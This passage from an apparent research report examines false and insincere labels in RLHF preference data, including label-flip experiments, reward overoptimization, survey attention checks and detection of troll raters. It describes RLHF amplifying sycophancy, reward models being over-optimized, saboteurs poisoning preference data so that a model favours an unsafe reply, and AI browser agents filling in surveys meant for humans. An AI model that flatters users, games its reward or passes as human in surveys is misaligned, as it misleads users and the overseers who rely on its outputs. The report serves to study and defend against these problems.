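In the rare-harm example, suppose the original model gives the unsafe reply 9% of the time. Training on the sincere labels almost eliminates that reply. Training on the data with the 120 false labels raises its rate to 17% if *β* is 0.5, and to 80% if *β* is 0.1.

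Training amplifies correct preferences in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimization makes a behavior more common when it is overrepresented among high-scoring replies. They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each test prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

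They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Scattered errors that only weaken a correct preference may therefore do little harm, since training will still push the model in the right direction. But if false labels reverse the preference, the model's behavior gets worse the harder the developer optimizes.

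The raters who caused this bias may have been sincere. They may have thought it kinder to agree, or made the same mistake as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as in Anthropic's early project.

Optimization can also exploit errors that cancel on average. Random mistakes make a reward model overrate some replies and underrate others, and optimizing for the highest score tends to favor the overrated ones. Researchers call the result overoptimization, where the reward model's scores keep rising after the true quality of the replies starts to fall.

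In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They labeled comparisons using its scores, mislabeled 25% of them to imitate human disagreement, and trained smaller reward models on the result. Overoptimization occurred with both clean and noisy labels. To limit it, they trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting settings and used the lowest of the five scores. Using the lowest score to pick the best of many replies prevented overoptimization and improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model trained on the noisy labels. Averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

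This would help little against the 120 false labels. Five models trained on the same data would all learn to prefer the unsafe reply, so it would still rank higher when each reply is given its lowest score. The method helps with errors that arise by chance in training, because those differ between models.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that mislabeling 15% of the training data lowered the gold score of every optimization method it tested, including its own. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise argues that optimization amplifies a reward model's errors.

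### Experiments that add false labels

Several teams have added known amounts of false labels to preference data to measure how much noise it can tolerate. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model on summaries and dialogue, with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the trained model's outputs beat the original's.

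Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when under 30% of labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were. The trained model still beat the original more than half the time when 45% of labels were wrong, which is good evidence for the first view.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and found that reward models largely kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. The models' predictions moved towards 50% without reversing, as the first view's formula implies. With 30% of labels flipped, though, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. A model that kept 79% of an initial 70% accuracy would be right 55% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

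Accuracy also doesn't capture all the damage. Wu, whose experiment with secretly swapped replies is described under the fourth view, also flipped labels in Anthropic's data and trained two reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, but changed which reply it scored higher in 11% of test pairs. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 33% were wrong for the larger one. As noise increased, the smaller model's scores also tracked reply length more closely.

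Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged the choices with the model trained on unaltered labels. When half the labels were flipped, the choices were no better than random ones, yet the faulty reward model still gave them higher scores as the number of candidates grew. A developer watching those scores would have thought that training was going well. Wu also recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People used the data for months before anyone noticed the bug, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

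Safety judgments seem to withstand scattered noise fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced between 25% and 100% of labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. With half the labels random, the safety score was 0.878, compared with 0.636 on the difficult chat questions. With three-quarters random, the safety score was still 0.743, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. But the noise was spread across all subjects, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of people who seek out one kind of dangerous prompt.

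#### When the noise is not spread evenly

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise. One flipped labels uniformly at random, and in the other two, errors were more likely when the replies were close in quality. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm, which seems to support the idea that the harm depends on that rate. But none of the three concentrated errors on a particular subject or group of raters.

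The kind of noise did matter when Gao and colleagues tried to clean the data. Dropping close pairs helped with the two kinds of noise whose errors fell mostly on those pairs, but not with uniform flips. This filter would not remove a joker's vote for an obviously terrible reply either, because that pair is not close. It also used the gold reward model's scores, which a real developer would not have.

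Wu's experiment comes closer to testing concentration. Wu flipped 30% of labels either at random, only on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, or only on those with the smallest. The smaller model's preference changed on 20% of test pairs after the random flips, 23% after the large-gap flips, and 40% after the small-gap flips. The flip rate was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. Wu suggests that small-gap pairs have a disproportionate effect on what a reward model learns.

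This is mildly reassuring about jokers, who are more likely to mislabel clear pairs than close ones. Bukharin and colleagues' results with simulated robots are less encouraging. When they flipped the clearest quarter of comparisons, the robots lost most of their true reward, even with R3M. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Wu counted changed preferences on ordinary test pairs, while Bukharin and colleagues measured behavior after training against the reward, by which point small errors could have grown.

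| Simulated error | Tested by | Closest real rater |
|---|---|---|
| Flips spread evenly at random | Gao, Shen, Coste and their colleagues; Wu | Someone who slips or clicks at random |
| Flips mostly or only on close pairs | Gao and colleagues; Wu | Someone hurried or undecided |
| Flips only on the clearest pairs | Wu; Bukharin and colleagues | A joker who picks the obviously worse reply |
| Flips gathered on one harmless-looking or rare subject | None of these experiments | A joker or saboteur drawn to that subject |

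The researchers generated all of these errors by computer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* says its uniform flips are meant to represent human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but people's contradictions may be much less uniform. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* treats flips chosen by an attacker as a separate problem from random noise, and points to a gap in research on defending against them when a model trains on a fixed dataset.

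### What the unreliable labels in Anthropic's data look like

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked at errors already in the data. They had eight leading reward models judge the comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection, and counted how many agreed with each human label. For 7% of the labels, no model agreed, and for another 19%, only one to three did. Together these made up about 26% of all labels, but the share was much higher for harmlessness (39%) than for helpfulness (21%).

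One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The human rater preferred a reply that suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needed over one that recommended a dog bed, a pillow and toys. All eight models disagreed with the rater, who may have been joking, may have clicked the wrong button, or may have found the preferred reply charming.

To find out why labels were unreliable, three people reviewed 160 comparisons and explained their choices. They could also say that both replies were good or both were bad, which the original raters could not. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

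- mistakes by the original rater
- questions that depend on personal taste
- different ideas of what makes a reply good
- different thresholds for the same standard
- two harmful replies
- two false or irrelevant replies

Mischief is not on the list, but the reviewers had no way to detect it. They saw the prompt, the replies and the label, and a joke would have looked like a mistake. Mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases in which the reviewers and all eight models rejected the original label. The other sources support the fourth view's claim that many odd labels reflect taste, or a choice that even a sensible person could not make well.

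The team used these findings to build a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. They flipped labels that no reward model agreed with, removed harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label, and kept the rest, including most of those that seemed to depend on taste. They then trained the language model Llama-3-8B on the original data and on HH-Clean. GPT-4o judged the replies to 100 prompts, and the model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the time.

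That is a substantial improvement, although ties inflate the figure and 100 prompts is a small sample. It shows that some of the unreliable labels had not canceled out in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. It doesn't show that insincere labels did the harm, because the cleaning also removed pairs of bad replies that no rater could have labeled usefully. The cleaning removed nearly a third of the harmlessness comparisons, which could leave very few on a rare subject.

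### Which cleaning methods work

In *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets, including Anthropic's. For each method, they trained a model on the cleaned data and tested whether its replies were better than those of a model trained on the original data.

The most dependable method used six public reward models and removed a comparison if more than half of them disagreed with its label. It got the highest average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets, and won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Flipping the same labels was usually worse than removing them. On three of the four datasets, flipping led to a lower average score than training on the uncleaned data.

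One reason is that many of the suspicious labels belonged to poor prompts. Yeh and Li examined 50 comparisons that the six models had flagged in one dataset and found many greetings, vague questions and requests that lacked necessary information. Flipping a label can't fix such a comparison, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

The rare harm also shows why removing false labels is safer than flipping them. Flipping all 120 gives the safe reply 210 wins in 220 comparisons and raises its advantage to +3.04, more than sincere raters gave it. Removing them returns the advantage to +2.20. But a committee of reward models might also remove the ten sincere choices of the unsafe reply, which would make the data look unanimous.

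The judges' training data matter even more. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains reward models on the same dataset it is checking and treats the labels that least match their scores as probable mistakes. This can work well on ordinary data, and flipping those labels improved the reward model. But a reward model trained on the data with the 120 false labels scores the unsafe reply 0.37 higher than the safe one, so it would accept the jokers' labels and flag the 90 sincere choices of the safe reply as mistakes. Reward models trained on other data would probably flag the jokers' labels instead, unless the same kind of joker had contributed to those data too.

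Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no true labels to check against, so they could not measure how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed. A better final model doesn't prove that a method found false labels. One of the 13 methods ignored the labels and kept about 6,000 prompts that seemed complex, yet it had the highest win-or-tie rate on two datasets, 76% and 78%.

### An experiment with real insincere raters

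To test whether real insincere labels cancel out, a developer needs labels that raters admit they did not mean. The developer could get them through the follow-up interviews described earlier, ideally on a public website where people choose their own topics. Before collecting any votes, the developer should pick several rare topics and have a careful panel judge comparisons on them, as a standard independent of the website's users.

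The developer would then train reward models on four versions of the data:

1. All the labels.
2. The data without the labels that raters admitted were insincere.
3. The data without an equal number of other labels, chosen at random from the same subjects.
4. The data without the admitted insincere labels, but with the same number of random false labels spread over every subject.

The third version shows how much of any change comes from having fewer labels. The fourth shows whether ordinary simulated noise does the same damage as real mischief. The developer should train several language models against each reward model, with both weak and strong optimization. The panel should then judge their replies separately for each subject.

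If the first view is right, all four versions should give similar results even on the rare subjects. If the second view is right, the first and third versions, which keep the insincere labels, should do worse than the other two on some rare subjects, though the averages over all subjects should stay close. Stronger optimization should widen the gap wherever insincere labels have reversed a preference.

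A saboteur would not confess in an interview, so the third view needs a different test. The developer could hire a few people to mislead the model about a subject of their choice, working through ordinary accounts with the company's usual filters on. It would then check whether the finished model had changed on that subject and, if so, how many false labels that took.

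## Which survey checks still catch insincere respondents?

Survey researchers have used checks for decades to screen out careless and dishonest respondents, and anyone who collects ratings of chatbot replies can use the same checks. Most detect a single behavior, such as hurrying or skipping the instructions, so they work only if insincere people behave that way and honest people mostly don't. Even so, psychologists rely on them heavily. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, report that 42% of the articles in one leading psychology journal in 2019 used attention checks to exclude people.

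### Speed and straight-lining

A speed check removes people who finish too quickly to have read the questions. A straight-lining check removes people who pick the same option all the way down a list. Both take little effort, because survey software already records the answers and can easily record the times.

Survey checks miss most of the insincere respondents they are meant to catch. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, studied more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for Pew Research Center. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything. Between 4% and 7% of respondents from opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in panels recruited from randomly chosen home addresses.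 The check for answering too quickly missed 87% of the bogus respondents.

Many of them were also choosing answers by meaning, which a straight-lining check based on position can't detect. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump and 84% approved of the health care law known as Obamacare. They kept approving of everything when the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so they were reading at least enough to find the favorable one. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question, as if a company were paying for the survey. A rater with this habit would give every chatbot reply a thumbs-up. It is harder to guess what the same person would do when choosing between two replies, because there is no approving answer to pick.

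### Checks on whether people read the instructions

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a check that looks like an ordinary question. A paragraph tells readers to ignore the list of sports below it and click on the title instead. Anyone who ticks a sport has probably not read the paragraph.

Among 213 participants at New York University, 46% failed the check. Before it, they had taken part in two classic experiments. In one, they said how much they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. Half were told that the soda came from a run-down grocery store and half that it came from a fancy resort. In the full sample, the source made no detectable difference to the offers. Among people who passed the check, the average offer was $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. The answers of people who failed varied too much to show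 a reliable pattern.

In the follow-up experiment, 144 people took the check at the start, and nobody could continue without passing it. Fifty failed at first, and 35 of those passed on their second try. They then behaved much like everyone else, offering $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's. They could evidently answer properly once made to read, so a developer who removes every rater who fails may be losing people who could have given usable answers.

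In much larger tests since then, such checks have looked less useful. Lundmark and colleagues combined 66 experimental surveys from 2015 to 2019, with 194,433 respondents, of whom 40% failed an attention check. Dropping them raised the average experimental effect only from 0.05 to 0.06, and 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant either way. Even among those who failed, 22 effects were significant in the expected direction, so they had not ignored everything.

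Effects were clearly larger among people who could say which version of a story they had just read, and somewhat larger among people who followed a direct instruction to pick a particular answer. Passing a check with its instruction buried in a long paragraph, like the one about sports, made no difference on average. Each survey seems to have used a different check, so other differences between the surveys may explain part of the contrast.

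Still, a question about what someone has just read would suit preference data well. After a rater has seen the two replies to the panicking speaker, a developer could ask which one suggested a single practice run. A rater who doesn't know probably hasn't read both.

The most familiar kind of check tells respondents which answer to choose. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* finds that people who fail these checks also tend to hurry, straight-line, skip questions and contradict themselves. Passing is much less informative than failing. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 84% of bogus respondents passed a check that told anyone paying attention to choose "Silver". After the researchers removed everyone who failed this check or the speed check, bogus respondents still made up 3% to 7% of the opt-in samples.

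### Repeating questions and asking people if they were serious

In a consistency check, respondents answer the same questions twice. Schell, Godinho and Cunningham (2022), in *Using a consistency check during data collection to identify invalid responding*, used one while recruiting Canadians through Facebook for a trial about risky cannabis use. Applicants answered questions about their habits, then answered them again about two and a half days later. Of the 1,381 people who answered both times, the researchers excluded 626, or 45%.

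It is unlikely that nearly half of them were lying. Only 20 of the 626 later said they did not use cannabis. Almost all the others had changed at least one answer to "never", such as whether a friend or relative had ever expressed concern. The people excluded had mostly failed on a single point, and they tended to have milder cannabis problems than the people who stayed. Someone with a borderline problem can honestly answer "yes" one day and "never" another. Some applicants may have exaggerated to get into the trial, but Schell and colleagues accept that they may also have excluded valid respondents.

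Inconsistent answers to a few repeated questions are a weak basis for removing anyone, though patterns across hundreds of one rater's labels can be stronger evidence. A contradiction is more suspicious when both answers come from the same sitting. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that people who failed their check also answered oppositely worded questions about how much they like hard thinking less consistently than people who passed.

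Researchers can also ask people whether they took the survey seriously. Lundmark and colleagues tested a version that promised respondents full payment whatever they answered, then asked whether the researchers should use their data. Experimental effects were not detectably larger among those who said yes. People who failed Oppenheimer and colleagues' check rated their own motivation at 5.5 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for everyone else. Careless people may not know or admit that they were careless, or may answer this question carelessly too.

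### Pew's test of three methods

Trap questions have done better than most of these checks. The Pew study *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared them with two other methods. It surveyed 11,114 adults from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024, shortly after the US presidential election. Mercer let everyone complete the survey, then worked out whom each method would have excluded.

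Two of the four trap questions asked whether people used Fizzypress, a social media site that Pew had made up, and whether they had received payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which ceased to exist in 1920. The other two asked whether they had visited the International Space Station and whether they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a class with only two ships. Between 6% and 10% said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one.

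The second method was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated screening system, which asks a few short questions before a survey starts and checks the respondent's device, location and browser for warning signs. Forty-eight percent of the sample failed at least one of its tests. The most common problem was a poor written answer, followed by a habit of saying yes.

In voter-file matching, pollsters ask people for their name and address and look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and the pollsters matched 73% of those who did, so this method excluded 64% of the sample.

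Nobody knows which respondents were truly bogus, so Mercer looked for signs of bad data among the people who remained:

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents excluded | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a poor written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average gain for an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
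| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The results on yes-saying and written answers overstate how well trap questions and prescreening work. A trap question removes people who say yes to it, so fewer yes-sayers are bound to remain, and Sentry tests for both yes-saying and poor writing. The effect of answer order is a fairer test because neither method screens for it directly. Both cut it by roughly half, but trap questions removed far fewer people. Of the respondents trap questions flagged, 57% had given a poor written answer or said yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions, compared with 11% of those excluded by matching.

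If 9% of people always choose the top answer to a two-answer question and everyone else ignores the order, an answer gains 9 points by moving from the bottom to the top. Pew found an order effect of this size on a question about undocumented immigrants, where 43% chose "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when it came first and 34% chose it when it came second. A developer who shuffles pairs of replies can use the same calculation to estimate how many clicks depend on position. The calculation would not detect random clicking, which favors neither side.

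#### Why matching made the data worse

The people who refused to give their names and addresses were mostly good respondents. Only 3% of them were yes-sayers, meaning they said yes to at least 10 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching excluded all the refusers, who were the more careful half of the sample. It didn't lower the share of yes-sayers in the other half, which was still 12% among the people it matched. Some bogus respondents had evidently supplied details good enough to match, though possibly not their own. Among respondents under 30, the share of yes-sayers rose from a tenth before screening to a quarter of those matched.

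Pew's result suggests that developers who try to keep out fake accounts with an optional request for proof of identity could drive away people who value their privacy and keep those who will type anything to get paid. The damage may be smaller among volunteers, who earn nothing and so have less reason to supply false details.

#### Why bogus respondents favored the winner

All three methods made the election estimate less accurate. Trump won by about two points, and the unscreened survey showed a tie. After screening, the survey showed Harris ahead by three to seven points.

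The reason is that bogus respondents had favored Trump. He led by 29 points among people who gave poor written answers and by 30 among the yes-sayers. The survey shuffled the candidates, so these respondents weren't picking him because his name came first. They didn't reliably favor Republicans either. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, yes-sayers in three opt-in samples favored Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks it plausible that many of these people choose whoever won. The winner may be the easiest name to give, or the one that seems least likely to raise questions.

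The honest respondents included too many Harris supporters, and the false votes for Trump had hidden this. Errors in the turnout figures had also partly offset one another. A developer who judges filters by whether the final figures look right could therefore reject a good one. In preference data, raters who want to keep their jobs might similarly pick whichever reply they expect most people to like. Their labels would agree with the majority, so they would look like excellent raters.

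### Honest people who fail

A check can also remove people who answered honestly. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through their answers to questions with supposedly obvious answers, such as whether leprechauns pay them every two weeks. Some had sensible reasons for a "wrong" answer. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for CloudResearch, explain that a person might agree because they do get paid every two weeks, though not by leprechauns. Others would not rule out an interest in the made-up subject "parabanjology" because it sounded interesting.

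Curran and Hauser found that such answers were much more common on some questions than others, and that questions designed for the purpose worked better than improvised ones. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes a public collection of more than 660 such questions, so developers don't need to write their own.

Small changes in wording and layout can greatly affect how many people fail a check. In tests by the polling firm Morning Consult, 3% to 6% of people failed a simple math problem or word association, but 11% to 49% failed trick questions, such as one about a fake product. More than half failed a question that told them to select one item from a list and then told them to ignore this and select two. Many of those who failed had selected one of the two correct items. Another pollster, YouGov, found that people were more likely to pass a check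 if it came late in a survey or if a line break was removed.

Some people understand the instruction in an attention check and refuse to follow it. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022) estimate in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* that 61% of the people who failed their check did so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. An order to click "Silver" might irritate a doctor or programmer hired for their expertise just as much, and a developer who explains the check would lose fewer of them.

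Insincere people are usually a minority, so even a check with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest people than insincere ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are insincere and a check catches 16% of them, as the "Silver" question did. The check would catch eight insincere raters and miss 42. If 3% of the 950 honest raters also fail, it would flag about 28 of them, and more than three-quarters of the people removed would be honest.

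False alarms are worse when they fall mostly on one group. Pew's trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents. Mercer attributes this to bogus respondents who claim to be Hispanic, which fits the submarine results described earlier. But the same gap could appear if honest members of a group found the questions confusing. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* notes that researchers have had little statistical guidance on when they can validly exclude people who fail attention checks.

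### The joker who reads carefully

A joker who reads every word will pass any attention check, like the survey trolls described earlier. Such a check can make a sample look cleaner while leaving all the careful jokers in it.

A trap question has a better chance of catching jokers, because they may enjoy claiming to have visited the space station. Robinson-Cimpian's screener for school surveys works the same way. This approach misses people who prefer other jokes, so some researchers also ask respondents directly whether they were joking. In the New Zealand survey, more than two-thirds of the people who endorsed the raccoon army claim did not admit to joking, though a few may have been careless or sincere. Either question alone would have missed many of the suspicious respondents.

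Hoogeveen, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, combined the two approaches in a survey of 2,534 Dutch people. They asked respondents for their height, number of children and usual hours of sleep, and asked whether they gave humorous or insincere answers. They flagged anyone who gave at least two implausible answers to the factual questions or admitted to being insincere at least sometimes.

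The check flagged only 2.5% of respondents, compared with 21% to 22% in earlier work on conspiracy beliefs. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the topic and a more conscientious panel may explain the difference. They also used a stricter definition of an unusual height, which would flag fewer people. The flagged respondents were not consistently more likely to say they believed in ghosts, telepathy and other paranormal phenomena, so it isn't clear that the check found people who were joking about these beliefs.

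A developer who can't afford follow-up interviews could ask raters at the end of a session whether they had chosen any replies for fun. This would identify some casual jokers, but not saboteurs.

### Answers written by machines

Long before chatbots, people used other tools to avoid writing their own answers. When Kennedy and colleagues asked what respondents wanted elected leaders in Washington to get done, 176 answers were plagiarized. Two-thirds of these were passages from biographies of George Washington, which people had found by typing the question into a search engine.

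Chatbots have made insincere answers much harder to spot. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI system that completes surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. These checks are meant to catch people who aren't reading, and a language model can process every word of the instructions.

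Westwood's critics accept that this is possible but dispute how much it matters. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an AI agent that completes a survey someone has sent it, and an agent that maintains a survey account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second of these. To stay on a well-run panel, an agent would also have to build a believable history and pass checks on devices and accounts. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. The distinction is still useful, because passing a test in one survey is much easier than remaining unnoticed for months.

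Prolific also funded a study of the problem, which Retraction Watch describes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Researchers ran Prolific's detection tool on about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and it flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. On Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Most of the flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure, so the lead author suspects the answers came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in surveys automatically.

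Before using the tool, the researchers tested it on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, and it classified all of them correctly. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so some or all of the responses in the "fewer than 1%" could be false alarms. The participants also had high approval ratings. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific has not made it available to them.

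*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, makes a similar argument to Prolific's researchers. It quotes Litman, whose team found that apparent bots on Mechanical Turk were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

#### Traces left by people who use chatbots

A survey page can record what people do as well as what they answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded typing, mouse clicks, timing, and copying and pasting while 250 participants took a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The researchers suspected participants of using a language model if they pasted in substantial text from elsewhere in certain patterns, or said at the end that they had used one. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, although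 both groups had approval ratings above 98%.

The figure for Mechanical Turk is five times Retraction Watch's 16%, partly because the studies measured different things. Xu and Malkin wanted to find anyone who had help with even one written answer. They also had only about 50 people on each platform and no independent way to know who had used a chatbot.

Some other traces were less useful. The suspected chatbot users tended to take longer than everyone else, though the difference may have been chance, so a speed check would have missed many of them. They clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else, and flagging people who switched browser tabs produced many false alarms. Written questions with no obvious right answer gave better clues. For example, 16 of 46 suspected users named a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one person among everyone else.

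The suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice question about a passage they had just read, with 67% answering correctly compared with 91% of the others. The chatbots the researchers tried all got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If so, a simple question about the two replies could still catch careless raters who use chatbots for written tasks, but not those who ask a chatbot to make every choice.

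Asking Prolific participants not to use AI reduced the share suspected of using it from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could have been chance. Blocking copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce chatbot use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin recommend recording pasted text without blocking it.

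In February 2026, the researchers also tested three AI agents that can operate a web browser. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 trials. Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 trials in which the survey asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30. When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always reported that an AI had filled it in. A question about AI use is therefore worth asking, since it takes little effort to add, although people can build agents that behave differently, and these products have probably changed since.

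Preference comparisons involve no writing, but a developer could still record whether raters copy the replies. Honest raters also copy text to check a fact or run code, so the developer should talk to the rater before discarding the labels.

### Matching the check to the rater

The table roughly shows which raters each check is likely to catch. Expressive, strategic and hostile raters can pass all of these checks if they read carefully and misreport only the judgments they care about.

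| Check | Careless rater | Payment-seeker | Careful joker | Rater who asks a chatbot | Honest people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | If they rush | Rarely | No | Rarely | Fast readers |
| Straight-lining | If they favor one position | Rarely | No | No | People whose real answers are all alike |
| Instruction hidden in a paragraph | Often | Sometimes | No | Rarely | People who skim familiar text |
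| Blunt instruction | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Rarely | People who resent the order |
| Question about the replies just read | Often | Often | No | If they click for themselves | People who forget details |
| Trap question | If they tick "yes" | Often | If the false claim amuses them | Rarely | People who read it differently |
| Repeated question | If they answer at random | If they answer at random | If the joke changes | Unclear | People who are undecided |
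| Question about joking or AI use | Rarely | Sometimes | If they are willing to admit it | If they are willing to admit it | Few |
| Record of copying and pasting | No | If they paste answers | No | Often for writing, less for clicks | People who check facts elsewhere |

Researchers have used several of these checks on people's ratings of AI replies. The Prolific study that lost a quarter of its recruits used attention checks and speed limits, and Ghafouri and colleagues compared repeated scores in PRISM. The results above for trap questions, prescreening and questions about joking come from surveys, where they helped with some problems. They may not carry over to AI feedback, since a question about a fake social media site may not catch an insincere person who rates chatbots for a living.

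To find out whether a check improves the data, a developer would have to compare the effect of removing the raters who fail it with the effect of removing the same number of other raters at random, not just count the failures. The same is true of labels that raters admit were insincere.

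## Can a rater's record separate trolls from dissenters?

An attention check tests a rater at one moment. A developer who groups labels by rater can also look for patterns across them, such as repeated disagreement with everyone else. Machine-learning researchers hope to find "trolls" this way. The term usually means raters who give wrong labels on purpose, but some papers also use it for careless ones.

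Suppose two raters choose the blunt reply whenever a user is in distress, while everyone else chooses the warm one. One sincerely thinks briskness helps, and the other is joking. Their labels are identical, so any method that uses only the labels will keep both raters or remove both. The developer can still choose what makes a record suspicious, such as disagreeing with other people, contradicting oneself or getting easy questions wrong, but each choice risks removing different honest people.

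### SafetyMix: a crowd that is half trolls

Ju and colleagues, who collected the figures on rude messages to BlenderBot 3, also built a benchmark called SafetyMix. Its raters submit short messages and label each one safe or unsafe. The messages and their correct labels came from real crowdworkers, but the researchers invented the raters. They gave each rater about ten messages and corrupted the trolls' labels according to a fixed rule. In every test with trolls, half the raters were trolls and the rest were "helpers", who labeled everything correctly.

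The researchers trained a classifier on the labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled messages. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would give a 50% error rate. People wrote the "hard" messages to fool a classifier, for example by being offensive without using offensive words.

| Type of troll | What the trolls submit | Plain training | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious raters and labels removed | Perfect removal |
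|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | – | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels flipped | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Hard messages, 80% of labels flipped | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | All kinds of messages, all marked safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | All kinds of messages, all marked unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
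| Gaslight | Only hard unsafe messages, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained the classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and removed every label that did not match the prediction. With standard trolls, this cut the error from 31% to 19%. The error fell to 12% when they also used each rater's record, first discarding everyone whose labels failed to match too often and then removing the remaining mismatches. Even perfect removal left an error of 8%, because it left less data to train on.

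Discarding all of a rater's labels without checking them individually worked less well, with an error of 23%. Standard trolls label some messages correctly, and this method discards those labels too.

SafetyMix is a severe test because standard trolls make 40% of the labels wrong and the classifier had only 200 messages to learn from, so errors had little chance to average out. The benchmark also has no dissenters, since every message has one correct label and helpers always give it, so it can't be used to measure how many sincere minority opinions a method would delete. With standard trolls, the most accurate method found 83% of the troll examples, but, worryingly, 46% of the examples it removed were not trolling.

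#### Why gaslight trolls are so hard to catch

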